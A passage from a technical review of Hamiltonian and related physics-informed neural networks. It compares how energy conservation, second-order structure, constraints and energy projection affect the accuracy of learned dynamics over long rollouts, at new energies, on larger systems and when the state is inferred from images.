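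Using sines and cosines generally helped too, because raw angles can represent the same position with different numbers, such as 0 and 2π. The kinetic–potential split helped on the two-link and four-link pendulums but not on the single pendulum or the gyroscope. Zhong and colleagues say the single pendulum is simple enough to learn without the split, but they do not explain the gyroscope result. The split also helped the Lagrangian networks on the multi-link pendulums. All Lagrangian networks already have the second-order bias because they predict accelerations, so their improvement must have another cause, most likely that the split gives them simpler functions to learn.

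The true energy drifted in all ten models' rollouts, and it drifted least in the two models with explicit constraints. Zhong and colleagues say the smaller drift explains why those two models predicted better. The smaller drift could equally be a result of the better predictions, since more accurate forces would reduce both drift and prediction error. The benchmark also can't measure how much conservation contributes, because it includes no model without built-in conservation.

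Finzi and colleagues had found the same advantage in 2020. On the two-link pendulum, their constrained networks had a lower error after training on 20 trajectories than an HNN did after 200 or a plain Neural ODE after 1,600. Both the constrained networks and the HNN conserve energy, so conservation can't explain the tenfold difference in training data between them.

The constraints also give the network information about which parts are connected, so the gain doesn't come only from simpler functions. When Finzi and colleagues removed one constraint from a three-link pendulum, their model's error rose from less than a hundredth of an HNN's to slightly more than the HNN's. In principle, the model could have learned an energy that acted something like a stiff spring in place of the missing rod, but this didn't work well in practice.

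Thangamuthu (2022), in *Unravelling the Performance of Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems*, also found that adding explicit constraints and separating kinetic from potential energy significantly improved graph networks. When modeling a jointed mechanism, the choice of coordinates and constraints may therefore matter more than the choice between an HNN and a second-order Neural ODE.

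### What the second-order bias cannot explain

The HNN in Kemunto and colleagues' experiment was a single generic network that did not split energy into kinetic and potential parts. Both it and the plain network modelled rates of change, and neither had a second-order bias, so these two assumptions cannot explain why the HNN's energy drift was 42 times lower than the plain network's at t = 100. A simpler target function probably doesn't explain it either, because the pendulum's energy, p²/2 + 1 − cos q, is no simpler than its rates of change, p and −sin q.

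The HNN did fit the rates of change slightly better. The plain network's squared error on test data was 1.8 times the HNN's, so its typical error was about a third larger. That difference alone would change the drift by a similar proportion, not by a factor of 42. The best remaining explanation is that the HNN's errors came from an energy function and so largely cancelled over each swing, as in the spring example. Kemunto and colleagues claim more broadly that the architecture causes the gain. The narrower claim that conservation causes it depends on ruling out the other assumptions in this way.

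Gruver and colleagues may have seen so little of this effect because their rollouts were too short. Even twenty times the training length can be a short time. In the 2020 study from which they took their pendulum chains, the training segments lasted 0.12 seconds and the main test rollouts 3 seconds, roughly one and a half swings of a metre-long pendulum on Earth. If Gruver and colleagues used similar lengths, their rollouts ended before slow energy drift could build up much. In Kemunto and colleagues' experiment, the HNN's trajectory error was only 1.6 times lower after about three swings, and its large advantage appeared later.

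Kemunto and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because neither of their two systems is chaotic and they didn't test a second-order Neural ODE. On the pendulum, such a network might have done as well as the HNN, because it would conserve an energy if its learned acceleration didn't depend on velocity. Their study therefore shows that a conserving network with no second-order bias can beat a plain one. This is compatible with Gruver and colleagues' finding that, on larger systems and probably over fewer swings, a second-order network can get most of the same benefit without built-in conservation.

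To measure how much conservation adds once a network has the second-order bias, one could compare two second-order networks that take only positions as input. One would output the force directly, and the other would output a potential V and use −∇V as the force. Both would use the same masses, recordings, network size and integrator, so the only intended difference would be whether the force has to come from a potential.

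A spring pendulum in Cartesian coordinates would be a good test system because its forces are about as complex as its energy. It also has at least two position coordinates. With only one, both networks would conserve an energy. The rollouts should last hundreds of swings and cover both low energies, where the motion is regular, and higher ones, where it is chaotic. Researchers should report state error and energy drift separately at each rollout length, and should not limit the comparison to models with equal rollout error. If conservation matters, the gap between the two networks should widen with time, at least where the motion is regular.

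Wang and colleagues tested a linear version of this comparison on coupled oscillators. Restricting the model to forces derived from an energy made a difference only when the training forces were contaminated. With neural networks, the result may likewise depend on whether noise or imperfect training introduces circulating forces.

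## Does the advantage hold at energies and system sizes never seen in training?

Conserving a learned energy does not by itself make a Hamiltonian neural network (HNN) accurate at energies above those in its training data. In a test on six systems, three networks that preserve Hamiltonian structure failed at these higher energies. A fourth did well because its designers had built in physics beyond energy conservation. Networks have less trouble with systems larger than those in training. A network made of reusable parts can often predict their motion, whether or not it conserves energy.

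### Four networks above their training energies

Li and colleagues compared four networks of similar size:

- an HNN with one generic network;
- a SympNet, which preserves phase-space area without learning an energy;
- a frequency-split HNN (FS-HNN), their own earlier design, which learns separate energy terms for fast and slow motion;
- a Local Multiscale HNN (LM-HNN), their new design, which splits the energy into kinetic and potential parts and builds both from small networks that see only a few neighbouring coordinates.

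Each network was trained three times on noise-free simulations of a pendulum, a double pendulum, three chains of eight masses joined by nonlinear springs, and a pair of coupled oscillators, one about 100 times slower than the other. The three chains differ only in how a spring's energy depends on its stretch. The FPUT chain, named after Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and Tsingou, adds cubic and quartic terms to the energy of an ordinary spring, while the Toda and Morse chains use exponential formulas.

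The table gives the error at the last step of rollouts from energies not seen in training, divided by the variance of the true motion. A model that always predicted the average state of the trajectory would score about 1.

| System | Training energies | Test energies | HNN | SympNet | FS-HNN | LM-HNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.05 to 4 | 6 and 8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
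| Double pendulum | 0.5 to 5 | 7 and 9 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FPUT chain | 0.05 to 2 per mass | 2.5 and 3 per mass | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.065 |
| Toda chain | 0.05 to 2 per mass | 2.5 and 3 per mass | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.013 |
| Morse chain | 0.05 to 2 per mass | 2.5 and 3 per mass | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.0048 |
| Fast–slow oscillators | 0.04 to 2.48 | 0.05 to 4.56 | 0.48 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.14 |

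In most cases, the first three networks did no better than that constant guess. The last row is a weaker test of new energies because most of its starting states have energies that the training data cover, even though their swings are larger.

On the pendulum, the HNN clearly failed to extrapolate. Its error was 0.000027 at energies within the training range and about 50,000 times as large at energies 6 and 8. The LM-HNN's error did not increase. On the Toda and Morse chains, however, the HNN had errors of 0.70 and 0.51 even within the training range. It never learned those chains well, so its errors at higher energies are weak evidence about extrapolation.

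Accurate rollouts within the training range did not guarantee accurate ones outside it. On the fast–slow oscillators, the FS-HNN had an error of 0.0021 on ordinary test states, close to the LM-HNN's 0.0018. When Li and colleagues multiplied those states by 1.5, the FS-HNN's error rose to 2.7 and the LM-HNN's to 0.14.

### Why a faster pendulum defeats a generic network

At energy 8, the pendulum's momentum ranges from 3.46 at the top of the circle to 4 at the bottom, always above the training maximum of 2.83. The angle changes at the rate ∂H/∂p, which equals p for the true energy. No training example constrains a generic HNN's estimate of this rate, ∂Ĥ/∂p, at momenta above 2.83, so the speed it predicts there depends on how the network extrapolates.

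Suppose that Ĥ is perfect up to a momentum of 2.83 and then increases linearly with p at the same slope, as networks with some common activation functions eventually do. Above that momentum, the predicted angle changes at a constant rate of 2.83. If the pendulum starts at the bottom with energy 8 and runs for 10 time units, the length of the test rollouts, the real pendulum goes round 5.9 times and ends nearly back at the bottom, while the predicted one goes round 4.5 times and ends at the top.

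The learned energy stays exactly constant, and the true energy of the predicted motion is at most about 7 per cent too low. The prediction fails because the pendulum moves along roughly the right energy contour at the wrong speed.

The LM-HNN's energy for the pendulum has the form

Ĥ = ½ a(q) p² + V(q).

One network learns a(q), which should equal 1 at every angle, and another learns V(q). Both take only the sine and cosine of the angle as inputs, and the training data include full rotations, which cover every angle. At energy 8, the networks therefore only interpolate between angles covered in training, and the model extrapolates to the new momentum through the fixed p² term.

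Li and colleagues give the same explanation. They also rule out the sine and cosine inputs as the cause, because their generic HNN received them too. The advantage comes from specifying in advance that kinetic energy is quadratic in momentum. Splitting the energy into K(p) + V(q) would not have been enough, because a network for K would still have to extrapolate to momenta above 2.83.

Symplectic ODE-Net made this assumption long before the LM-HNN, in 2019, with a learned mass matrix, but the comparison includes no such network. A network like it might do about as well as the LM-HNN on the pendulum, which has only one angle and so gives the LM-HNN's local terms nothing to divide up.

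A network without a built-in energy could benefit in the same way if it used the second-order bias and predicted acceleration from the angle alone. Its equation dq/dt = p would be correct at any speed, and the acceleration at a given angle, −sin q, would be the same at energy 8 as at energy 1. If the network also took velocity as an input, it would have to extrapolate in the same way as the generic HNN.

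### How a new total energy can have familiar parts

A chain at a higher energy has larger momenta, which the p² term again handles, but its springs also stretch further. The LM-HNN writes the potential energy as a sum over springs. In its simplest form,

V = v(s₁) + v(s₂) + … + v(s₉),

where each s is the stretch of one spring and the same small network supplies v every time. The full model also uses networks that see three or five neighbouring springs, and it learns how much weight to give each size of window.

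The energies in the experiment show why this helps. At the highest test energy, 3 units per mass, the eight-mass chain has a total energy of 24. If half of that is in the nine springs, each holds about 1.3 on average. The highest total energy in training is only 16, but Li and colleagues started half of the training trajectories with 55 to 95 per cent of the energy in the springs, which gives an average of up to 1.7 per spring. A typical spring at the new energy is therefore within the range the network has learned, although the chain as a whole is in a state unlike any in the training data.

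Sharing one network between the springs also gives that network more examples to learn from. The 3,200 recorded states of the chain contain 28,800 spring stretches, and each one is an example of the same function of one variable. The generic HNN has to learn a function of 16 variables from the same 3,200 states.

This only works while each part stays within the range seen in training. Energy can gather in one spring and stretch it further than any spring in the training data. Li and colleagues link the LM-HNN's larger errors on the chains to such stretches. Its error at higher energies was about twice its error in the training range on the Toda chain, three times on the Morse chain and thirteen times on the FPUT chain. On the fast–slow oscillators it was nearly 80 times as large, probably because the scaled starting states led to positions the potential network hadn't seen in training, where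 the p² term doesn't help.

### What had to be supplied by hand

To find out which parts of the LM-HNN mattered, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the rollout error on two chains.

| Version | FPUT chain | Toda chain |
|---|---|---|
| Full LM-HNN | 0.0049 | 0.0067 |
| Kinetic and potential energy not separated | 0.038 | 0.071 |
| Networks see the whole chain | 0.055 | 0.38 |
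| A different network for each mass and spring | 0.0035 | 0.019 |

Local terms mattered most, followed by the kinetic–potential split. Sharing networks had no consistent effect on accuracy, though it cut the number of parameters from 228,537 to 26,892. All these tests used energies within the training range, so they show what helps the model fit the chains, and the ranking could differ at higher energies. The pendulum example suggests that the quadratic kinetic term would matter more there.

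The model's assumptions also have to be correct. In one variant of the FPUT chain, the kinetic energy included products of neighbouring momenta. An LM-HNN whose kinetic term did not allow such products had an error of 1.6 within its training range, about as bad as the generic HNN's errors at unseen energies on the ordinary chains. A version that allowed them had an error of 0.015. In another variant, extra springs joined each mass to its second neighbour. A model that took one spring at a time as input had an error of 0.87, compared with 0.13 for the generic HNN. A model that took three neighbouring springs at a time had an error of 0.0009.

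All of these models conserve a learned energy exactly, but this does not correct a wrong assumption about the energy's form. More data would not help either, because the model cannot represent the correct energy. Combining several window sizes is reasonable when the range of the interaction is unknown, but it can reduce accuracy. On the ordinary FPUT chain, the full model's error was about 20 times that of the single-spring window.

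For the double pendulum, the designers also specified that the mass matrix depends only on the difference between the two angles, and that the potential is a sum of functions of each angle and of that difference. A mechanical engineer would know this, but someone studying an unfamiliar system may not know as much about it. The very low errors on the two pendulums therefore show how well an HNN can predict motion when its user already knows most of the energy's form.

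### Repeating angles and recombined states

In *Periodic Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Khoo, Wu and colleagues (2024) built in a weaker assumption, that a pendulum's energy repeats with every full turn. They tried three ways of including it: adding the sines and cosines of the inputs, adding a loss term that penalizes different motion one period away, and using an activation function with a repeating component. They trained on 512 random states with angles between −2π and 2π, then tested on a region that extended one period further.

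The first two methods together worked best. On the pendulum, they reduced the squared error in the energy about a million-fold and the error in the vector field about a hundred-fold compared with an ordinary HNN. On the double pendulum, the ordinary HNN did not return usable numbers.

These gains are large, but they concern new angles, not new energies. The momenta in the test stayed between −1.2 and 1.2, as in training, and a pendulum that has made an extra turn is physically in the same state as before. Khoo and colleagues also reported success when the network had to learn the period, but their starting guess for every period was 2π, which is already correct for a pendulum. Li and colleagues' generic HNN still failed at higher energies, even though it received the sine and cosine of the angle.

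Separability can help a model predict slightly further outside its training data, because it lets the model combine a position from one recorded state with a momentum from another. In *Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Khoo and colleagues mostly tested this inside the training region, where every separable version fitted the energy and the vector field better than a generic HNN. They also ran one trajectory of ten coupled oscillators, with one starting position slightly outside that region. The separable network's error in true energy was 0.56, compared with 1.33 for the generic one, and its position error was 0.47, compared with 0.69. A single trajectory this close to the training data is only mild evidence that separability helps with extrapolation.

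### Can a network find the right continuation itself?

The random-feature HNN described earlier suggests that a model may not need the exact form of the energy. In *Extrapolating the emergence of Hamiltonian chaos with random-feature Hamiltonian neural networks*, Choi changed the strength μ of the nonlinear term in the Hénon–Heiles system and kept the energy at 0.13. Rescaling the coordinates makes this equivalent to keeping the standard system and changing its energy to 0.13μ². In those terms, the training energies ran from about 0.02 to 0.06, and the highest test energy was about 0.16, just below the 1/6 at which orbits can escape.

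Only the random-feature HNN came close to the true amount of chaos at that energy. But Choi checked both models on a related system, at settings between those used in training, and both gave nearly the right pattern of motion. Many energy functions fit the same training data but differ outside it.

Choi suggests that the random-feature network may have been biased toward a simpler continuation, and the settings that the automatic search selected fit this idea. One setting controls how sharply the learned energy can vary with μ. The search could select any value from 0.02 to 6, but it selected values between 0.02 and 0.05 for all four systems, so the network's features changed very gradually with μ. The true energy also changes gradually, since it is linear in μ for three of the systems and quadratic for the fourth. A gradual continuation may simply have suited these systems, and it could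 work badly for a system whose energy changes abruptly with μ.

These results also count against a 2020 claim by Miller and colleagues that an HNN trained only on ordered orbits can forecast chaos. They reasoned that the same energy function generates both. That holds if the network has learned the right function everywhere, but the conventional HNNs in Choi's tests had learned it only where they had data.

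### Would a plain network have done worse?

Li and colleagues' comparison and the other extrapolation studies above tested only networks that preserve energy or phase-space area. They show that conservation is not enough for accurate prediction at higher energies, but not whether an HNN has any advantage there over a plain vector-field network or a next-step predictor.

Direct comparisons are rare. In 2020, Miller and colleagues compared networks with and without built-in energy conservation on a spring. They trained both at energies below 1 and plotted the learned functions over a wider region. They wrote that extrapolation was "not good in either case", though further training improved both, and gave no error figures. The pendulum experiment by Kemunto and colleagues grouped trajectories by energy but drew its training and test states from the same region.

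A plain network may extrapolate better than an HNN on simple systems. *Uncertainty and Structure in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2023) points out that differentiating a network changes its activation function, so the study's Hamiltonian and plain models extrapolate differently far from the data. With one hidden layer of tanh units, a plain network's predicted rates level off at constant values. An HNN's rates come from the derivative of tanh, 1/cosh², which falls to zero. Far enough outside the data, such an HNN would predict that a fast pendulum barely moves, and the plain network would also be wrong, but perhaps by less.

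A spring makes the plain network's task even easier. Its rates of change, p and −q, are linear, whereas its energy is quadratic, so a network that extrapolates linearly would get the rates of change right and the energy wrong. The HNN would still conserve its own learned energy, so it might keep the advantage in very long rollouts. A useful experiment would be to train a generic HNN, a plain network and a second-order network whose force depends only on position, then test all three above the training energies. Adding an HNN with a built-in p² term would separate the effect of conservation from the effect of the quadratic form.

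### Larger systems

The evidence on system size includes networks without built-in energy conservation. Thangamuthu's 2022 benchmark trained thirteen graph networks on either five masses joined by springs or a pendulum with three links. It tested them, without retraining, on systems of up to 50 springs and pendulums of up to 20 links. The networks included Hamiltonian and Lagrangian designs, graph Neural ODEs, and one purely data-driven network.

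All the networks transferred to larger systems with errors similar to those on the smaller ones, and their ranking stayed much the same. On the springs, a Hamiltonian graph network with separate kinetic and potential energies was the most accurate, and the data-driven network was the least accurate. Built-in physics therefore lowered the error at every size, but networks without a learned energy transferred just as readily, so the ability to transfer comes from the graph design.

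The pendulum result also depended on information supplied by hand, because the benchmark used versions of the physics-based networks with explicit constraints for the longer pendulums. The top rod of a 20-link pendulum supports far more weight than that of a 3-link one, and a constrained model calculates this force from the equations for the rods instead of learning it. The pendulum rollouts lasted only one second, so they are a weak test of slow energy drift.

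A larger system does not by itself make built-in energy conservation more useful. In the benchmark's simulation of an elastic cube of 125 particles that was squeezed slightly and released, all the graph networks tested had comparable errors. Thangamuthu attributes this to the particles' small, non-chaotic movements.

*Rapid training of Hamiltonian graph networks using random features* (2025) reports a much larger jump. A Hamiltonian graph network trained on 3 × 3 systems accurately predicted 100 × 100 ones, which have over a thousand times as many parts. This is less surprising if each part interacts only with its nearest neighbours, because a 3 × 3 square lattice then already contains every kind of position found in a larger one: corners with two neighbours, edges with three and interior points with four.

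The same reasoning explains why models trained on chains cannot predict the motion of lattices, a failure reported in *Rapid training of Hamiltonian graph networks using random features*. Most parts of a lattice have more than two neighbours, but no part of a chain does, so the network has never encountered these surroundings in training. This is true even if the lattice has no more parts than the chain.

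Li and colleagues also varied the length of their chains, from 4 to 16 masses, but retrained the networks for each length. As the chains grew, the generic HNN's error rose from 0.03 to 0.5, while the LM-HNN's stayed at or below 0.006 with the same number of parameters. This shows that local terms make long chains easier to learn. The LM-HNN's shared networks could in principle run on a longer chain without retraining, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

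## Can an ordinary predictor learn to conserve energy, or be corrected to do so?

An ordinary network can predict motion accurately even though the energy of the predicted motion drifts. Researchers can train the network to keep the energy constant, or correct its predictions during the rollout, without redesigning it. Correction often works well when they know the formula for the energy. When a second network learns the energy from recordings, its errors limit how well the correction works, particularly outside the training range.

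### Small errors in the motion, larger ones in the energy

Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, trained a diffusion model on simulations of a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring. Diffusion models generate data by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. This one generates the change in state over a single time step, so it is a next-step predictor whose output is partly random. The table compares the model's rollout error with the standard deviation of the true energy along each trajectory, which should be zero.

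| System | Mean squared rollout error | Energy fluctuation, simulation | Energy fluctuation, model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectile | 0.0018 | 0.000015 | 0.11 | 7,500 |
| Pendulum | 0.00034 | 0.00000063 | 0.023 | 36,000 |
| Spring | 0.0064 | 0.0000011 | 0.025 | 23,000 |

The ratios make the failure look worse than it is. The fluctuation in the simulations is only numerical error, so a more precise simulator would raise the ratios without any change in the model. The absolute values are more useful. The pendulum's energy in these simulations can range from −9.8 to 4.5, and a fluctuation of 0.023 is about 0.2 per cent of that range. The trajectories also cover at most about half a full swing, so the test doesn't show how the energy would behave over many swings.

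The model produced these fluctuations even though Bukowski and colleagues guided it with a learned energy Ĥ. After each step, they moved the state towards the surface on which Ĥ has its starting value Ĥ₀:

s ← s − (Ĥ(s) − Ĥ₀) ∇Ĥ(s) / ‖∇Ĥ(s)‖².

An error in Ĥ is a likelier cause of the remaining fluctuation than the one they give, which is that the correction is soft and lets errors build up. Their explanation is doubtful because the formula restores the learned energy almost completely when the deviation is as small as one step normally causes. The squared correlation between Ĥ and the true energy was 0.9999, which still leaves a typical error of 1 per cent of the spread in energies. For the pendulum that is roughly 0.03, slightly more than the measured fluctuation. There are no results for the same model without guidance, so it isn't clear how much the guidance helped.

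### Finding a conserved quantity in recordings

To learn a conserved quantity, Bukowski and colleagues train a network f that outputs one number for each state. The loss has two parts:

loss = average of (f(s_{t+1}) − f(s_t))² + λ max(0, ε − Var f(s₀)).

The first part penalises changes in f from one time step to the next. A network could make this penalty zero by giving every state the same number, so the second part requires f to differ between the starting states of different trajectories.

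Quantities other than the energy can also satisfy this loss. If E stays constant, so do E² and every other function of E. The system may also conserve other quantities. A projectile without air resistance keeps its horizontal velocity v_x constant, and also v_y²/2 + gy and gx + v_x v_y, where g is the strength of gravity. Any mixture of the three would satisfy the loss equally well.

The choice is even wider when the recordings cover only a small region. Near any state that isn't at rest, a system described by d numbers has d − 1 independent conserved quantities, although few of them may exist across the whole phase space. In *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws*, Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2026) therefore treat any conservation law learned from data as local unless the data cover the whole phase space. When they enlarged the training region in stages, the number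 of conserved quantities their networks could find fell towards the number that hold everywhere.

To select the energy, Bukowski and colleagues add an alignment term that puts f and the true energy on the same scale and compares them at the start of each trajectory. With this term, the squared correlation between f and the true energy was at least 0.996 on all three systems. Without it, the squared correlation was 0.711 for the projectile, 0.0006 for the pendulum and 0.0002 for the spring. The successful version therefore needed the true energy as a label and didn't discover it from motion alone.

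The near-zero correlations more likely arose because the loss hardly penalised f for changing than because there were many valid answers. The time steps are so short that even the spring's position, which isn't conserved, has a mean squared change per step of only 0.025 per cent of its variance. The network may have learned a similar quantity, which changes little per step but isn't conserved. The many valid answers are at most part of the explanation because, for a spring or a swinging pendulum, every smooth conserved quantity is a function of the energy, and any function that rises steadily with energy would correlate with it.

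The form of f and the length of training also mattered. A model that adds up simple terms, such as squared velocity and the cosine of the angle, reached a squared correlation of only 0.781 on the pendulum after a short training run. It had mostly learned the kinetic energy and missed the potential energy. Training it with twice as many passes through fifty times as much data raised the squared correlation to 0.9998.

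With 1 per cent noise in the states, a general network with the alignment term scored 0.993 on the projectile and the spring and 0.978 on the pendulum. A network with separate kinetic and potential terms, which had scored at least 0.9999 on clean data, scored 0.987 on the projectile and the spring and 0.986 on the pendulum. The general network had scored lower on clean data but scored higher with noise on the projectile and the spring. Each condition had only one training run, so this is weak evidence that the general network handles noise better.

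An HNN avoids most of this ambiguity because it also computes the motion from its learned energy. If Ĥ² replaced Ĥ, every arrow would become 2Ĥ times as long, and the arrows would no longer match the recorded speeds.

### Keeping the quantities that improve prediction

*Noether Networks* (Alet, Doblar and colleagues, 2021) instead selects conserved quantities by testing whether holding them constant makes predictions more accurate. The method is named after Noether's theorem, which links each continuous symmetry of a physical system to a conserved quantity.

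The method predicts every trajectory twice. A base network makes a first prediction, and a second function g measures how far its own value strays from the start:

Σ |g(x₀) − g(x_t)|².

One gradient step then adjusts the base network's weights to reduce this sum for that trajectory, and the adjusted network predicts again. Training changes g to bring the second prediction closer to the recording. Training doesn't favor a constant g, because it produces no adjustment and so can't improve the prediction.

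For the pendulum, Alet and colleagues searched 41,460 formulas for g. They found 210 that stayed nearly constant along the recordings, so constancy alone was not enough to identify the energy. They tried each of the 210 in the prediction procedure, and the best was p² − 2.99 cos q, where the true energy is equivalent to p² − 3 cos q. It reduced the root-mean-square prediction error from 0.0563 to 0.0423, almost exactly what the true formula achieved. On a spring the method also found the right formula, but the error fell only from 0.0174 to 0.0165.

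The gain was much larger on recordings of a real pendulum, which slowly loses energy. The error was less than a tenth of the base network's and also lower than an HNN's. A single gradient step only encourages conservation, so the predicted energy can still fall a little, as the real pendulum's does.

Alet and colleagues also prove, for a simplified class of models, that conserving g lowers an upper limit on the gap between training and test error. The proof requires g to stay exactly constant, which one gradient step doesn't achieve. It also assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover energies higher than those in training.

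### Penalties, partial corrections and exact projection

A penalty adds a term to the training loss for any change in energy, or for breaking a related rule, as the symplectic penalty described earlier does. It applies only during training. A partial correction acts during the rollout and moves the state part of the way back to its starting energy. Exact projection moves it all the way, usually to the nearest state with that energy.

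Projection can also act on the predicted arrow F instead of the state. White, Büttner and colleagues (2024), in *Projected Neural Differential Equations for Learning Constrained Dynamics*, remove the part of the arrow that would change the energy. For a single conserved energy E, the new arrow is

F − ∇E (∇Eᵀ F) / ‖∇E‖².

This arrow is perpendicular to ∇E, so E stays constant apart from integration error.

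| Method | Guarantee during a rollout | Effect of a wrong learned energy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | None | Pulls the fit away from the data, though the data still pull back |
| Partial correction | Keeps the deviation in learned energy bounded, if each step's error is small | Pulls good predictions towards the wrong surface |
| Exact projection | Keeps the learned energy constant | Holds every prediction on the wrong surface |

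Suppose each predicted step raises the energy by 0.001 and a partial correction then removes a tenth of the total deviation. The deviation levels off at 0.009, whereas without correction it would reach 1 after 1,000 steps. A stronger correction leaves a smaller deviation, but White and colleagues point out that in a continuous-time model it can force the integrator to take much smaller steps.

Wang (2026), in *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?*, gives a bound that connects a learned quantity C to the true energy. Suppose that some function of C, with slope at most L, matches the true energy to within η, and that C changes by at most δ per step. After n steps, the true energy has changed by at most

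2η + Lnδ.

Exact projection makes δ zero, which removes the part of the limit that grows with time and leaves 2η. The same kind of limit applies to an HNN with a slightly wrong learned energy. *GENERIC-FNO* (2026) reports a heat-flow experiment in which the learned energy stayed constant to machine precision but the physical energy did not settle at its correct value.

Projecting onto a wrong energy can make even a perfect predictor wrong. In the earlier example, an HNN learned a spring's energy from small swings of a pendulum. If we project the pendulum's exact arrows onto the contours of that energy, a pendulum that should go over the top swings back instead.

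### Tests on longer time spans and new energies

Pal, Edelman and Rackauckas (2025) compared all three methods in *Semi-Explicit Neural DAEs*, using known formulas for the conserved quantities. They trained the networks on motion lasting up to 10 time units, then predicted motion up to 1,000, starting from new states drawn from the training distribution. The table gives the mean relative error in the state for the best tested version of each method. All the networks in it are second-order Neural ODEs.

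| System | Held constant | No constraint | Penalty | Partial correction | Exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Energy | Diverged | Diverged | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Nonlinear spring in two dimensions | Energy and angular momentum | 1.19 | Diverged | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Two bodies | Angular momentum | 3.54 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Exact projection kept the conserved quantities much closer to constant than the other methods did, but it had the lowest state error on only one of these three systems. For the ordinary spring, holding the energy constant also holds the size of the oscillation constant, so nearly all the remaining error must be in the timing. The two-body errors varied so much between trajectories that the order of the last three methods on that system means little.

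The nonlinear spring bears on the earlier question of whether conservation adds anything to the second-order bias. The unconstrained network already had that bias, and projection still reduced its error more than twentyfold. Conserving angular momentum could account for some of that reduction. But when White and colleagues imposed only energy conservation on the same system, their projected network also predicted the state better than an unconstrained one, on average over 100 unseen starting states. In their power grid simulation, however, projection enforced the known power constraints far more accurately but barely changed the state predictions.

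Projection can also help when the network has to learn the conserved quantities. In *FINDE*, Matsubara and Yaguchi (2022) trained a second-order Neural ODE on a double pendulum in Cartesian coordinates, together with another network whose outputs the projection held constant. With five learned quantities, the valid prediction time rose from 0.11 to 0.59 of the test trajectory, although the error over a single step hardly changed. With six, it fell to 0.005. The real system has five conserved quantities in these coordinates, the energy and four that come from the fixed lengths of the rods, so holding a sixth constant rules out some of the true motion. Energy conservation probably isn't the main source of the gain, because one learned quantity raised the prediction time only to 0.16.

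*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) reports a smaller improvement from partial correction. Bao trained three copies of DreamerV3, a network that predicts video using an internal state, on a frictionless pendulum. Bao then found a function of the internal state that stayed nearly constant and closely tracked the energy. Moving the internal state 40 per cent of the way back to this function's starting value at each step cut the error over 50 frames by 2.9 to 3.5 per cent. Holding random functions constant typically raised the error by 54 per cent, but for one of the three copies, 3 of the 20 random functions worked better than the learned one. Bao found the function and tested the correction on the same trajectories, so the improvement on new ones could be smaller.

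*Hamilton-Jacobi Networks* (Saltzis and Tefas, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about new energies, because it measured how constant the learned quantities remained. Its network converts each state and its time into a set of numbers that should stay the same along a stretch of trajectory, and it can recover the starting state from those numbers. For the pendulum, the recovered starting state typically varied by 4 to 7 per cent of the distance the pendulum moved in phase space, rising to 20 to 22 per cent at energies outside the training range. On the Hénon–Heiles system, the variation rose from 7–12 per cent to about 30 per cent, even though the new energies began just above the training range.

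A correction that relied on such quantities would be less reliable at the energies where an ordinary predictor most needs correcting. Using a known energy formula avoids this problem, but the network must still predict the speed along each contour.

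## Does the advantage survive when the state must be inferred from images?

The advantage mostly doesn't survive, at least with the methods tested so far. In the largest benchmark, from 2021, the predictions of networks that conserve a learned energy usually became inaccurate sooner than those of ordinary networks. Their results on simple systems were more favorable in a 2026 comparison, but a model with a better encoder and no conservation law still outperformed them.

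### What the encoder has to find

Nearly all the networks discussed so far received a measured state, which a camera doesn't supply. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, none of which is an angle or a momentum, and a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. An encoder network therefore has to turn one or more frames into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state. A second network advances the latent state in time, and in most designs a decoder turns the result back into an image.

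A plain vector-field network can work with almost any smooth latent coordinates that tell different states apart. An HNN needs coordinates in which some energy function generates the motion. Take the spring, with dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q, and suppose the encoder outputs Q = q and P = e^p. This loses no information, since p = ln P. The motion becomes

dQ/dt = ln P,  dP/dt = −QP.

The divergence of this field is −Q, but a Hamiltonian field must have zero divergence. So no function Ĥ(Q, P) can produce the motion, although a plain network could learn it. Training discourages such coordinates because they lead to bad predictions, but nothing ensures that the encoder finds good ones.

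A latent state with more numbers than the system needs creates the opposite problem, because conservation then constrains the model too little. *SyMetric* (Higgins, Wirnsberger and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that avoids learning the motion by using one latent coordinate as a clock. In a simple version, Ĥ = p₃, so q₃ rises steadily, every other latent number keeps its starting value, and the learned energy is exactly constant. A powerful enough decoder can memorise which image belongs to each starting state and time. The predictions then look perfect until they go past the last time in the training data.

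### The pixel pendulum

In 2019, Greydanus and colleagues combined an HNN with an encoder and decoder. They recorded 200 simulated pendulum trajectories of 100 frames each and shrank the frames to 28 × 28 greyscale pixels. The encoder received two consecutive frames, so that it could detect velocity, and output two numbers, z_q and z_p. An auxiliary loss pushed z_p towards the change in z_q from one frame to the next. For a pendulum of constant mass, momentum is proportional to velocity, so this loss steers the encoder towards usable coordinates without supplying the true ones.

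The HNN and a plain network had almost the same test loss (0.018 and 0.017), but the HNN's squared energy error was about 60 times lower. The plain network's predicted pendulum soon lost energy, while the HNN's stayed close to the true motion for hundreds of frames.

The pendulum was an easy case because it never swung more than 30 degrees from the vertical, where its period is within 2 per cent of an equivalent spring's. The latent state also had only two numbers, so neither was spare to track time.

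### Seventeen datasets

Botev and colleagues ran a much broader test. Eleven of their 17 datasets show a spring, a pendulum, a double pendulum or two orbiting bodies. Some of these datasets vary the colours, positions and physical constants, and three of them also add friction. The other six show a camera moving round a room, small groups of atoms, and players adapting their strategies in two games.

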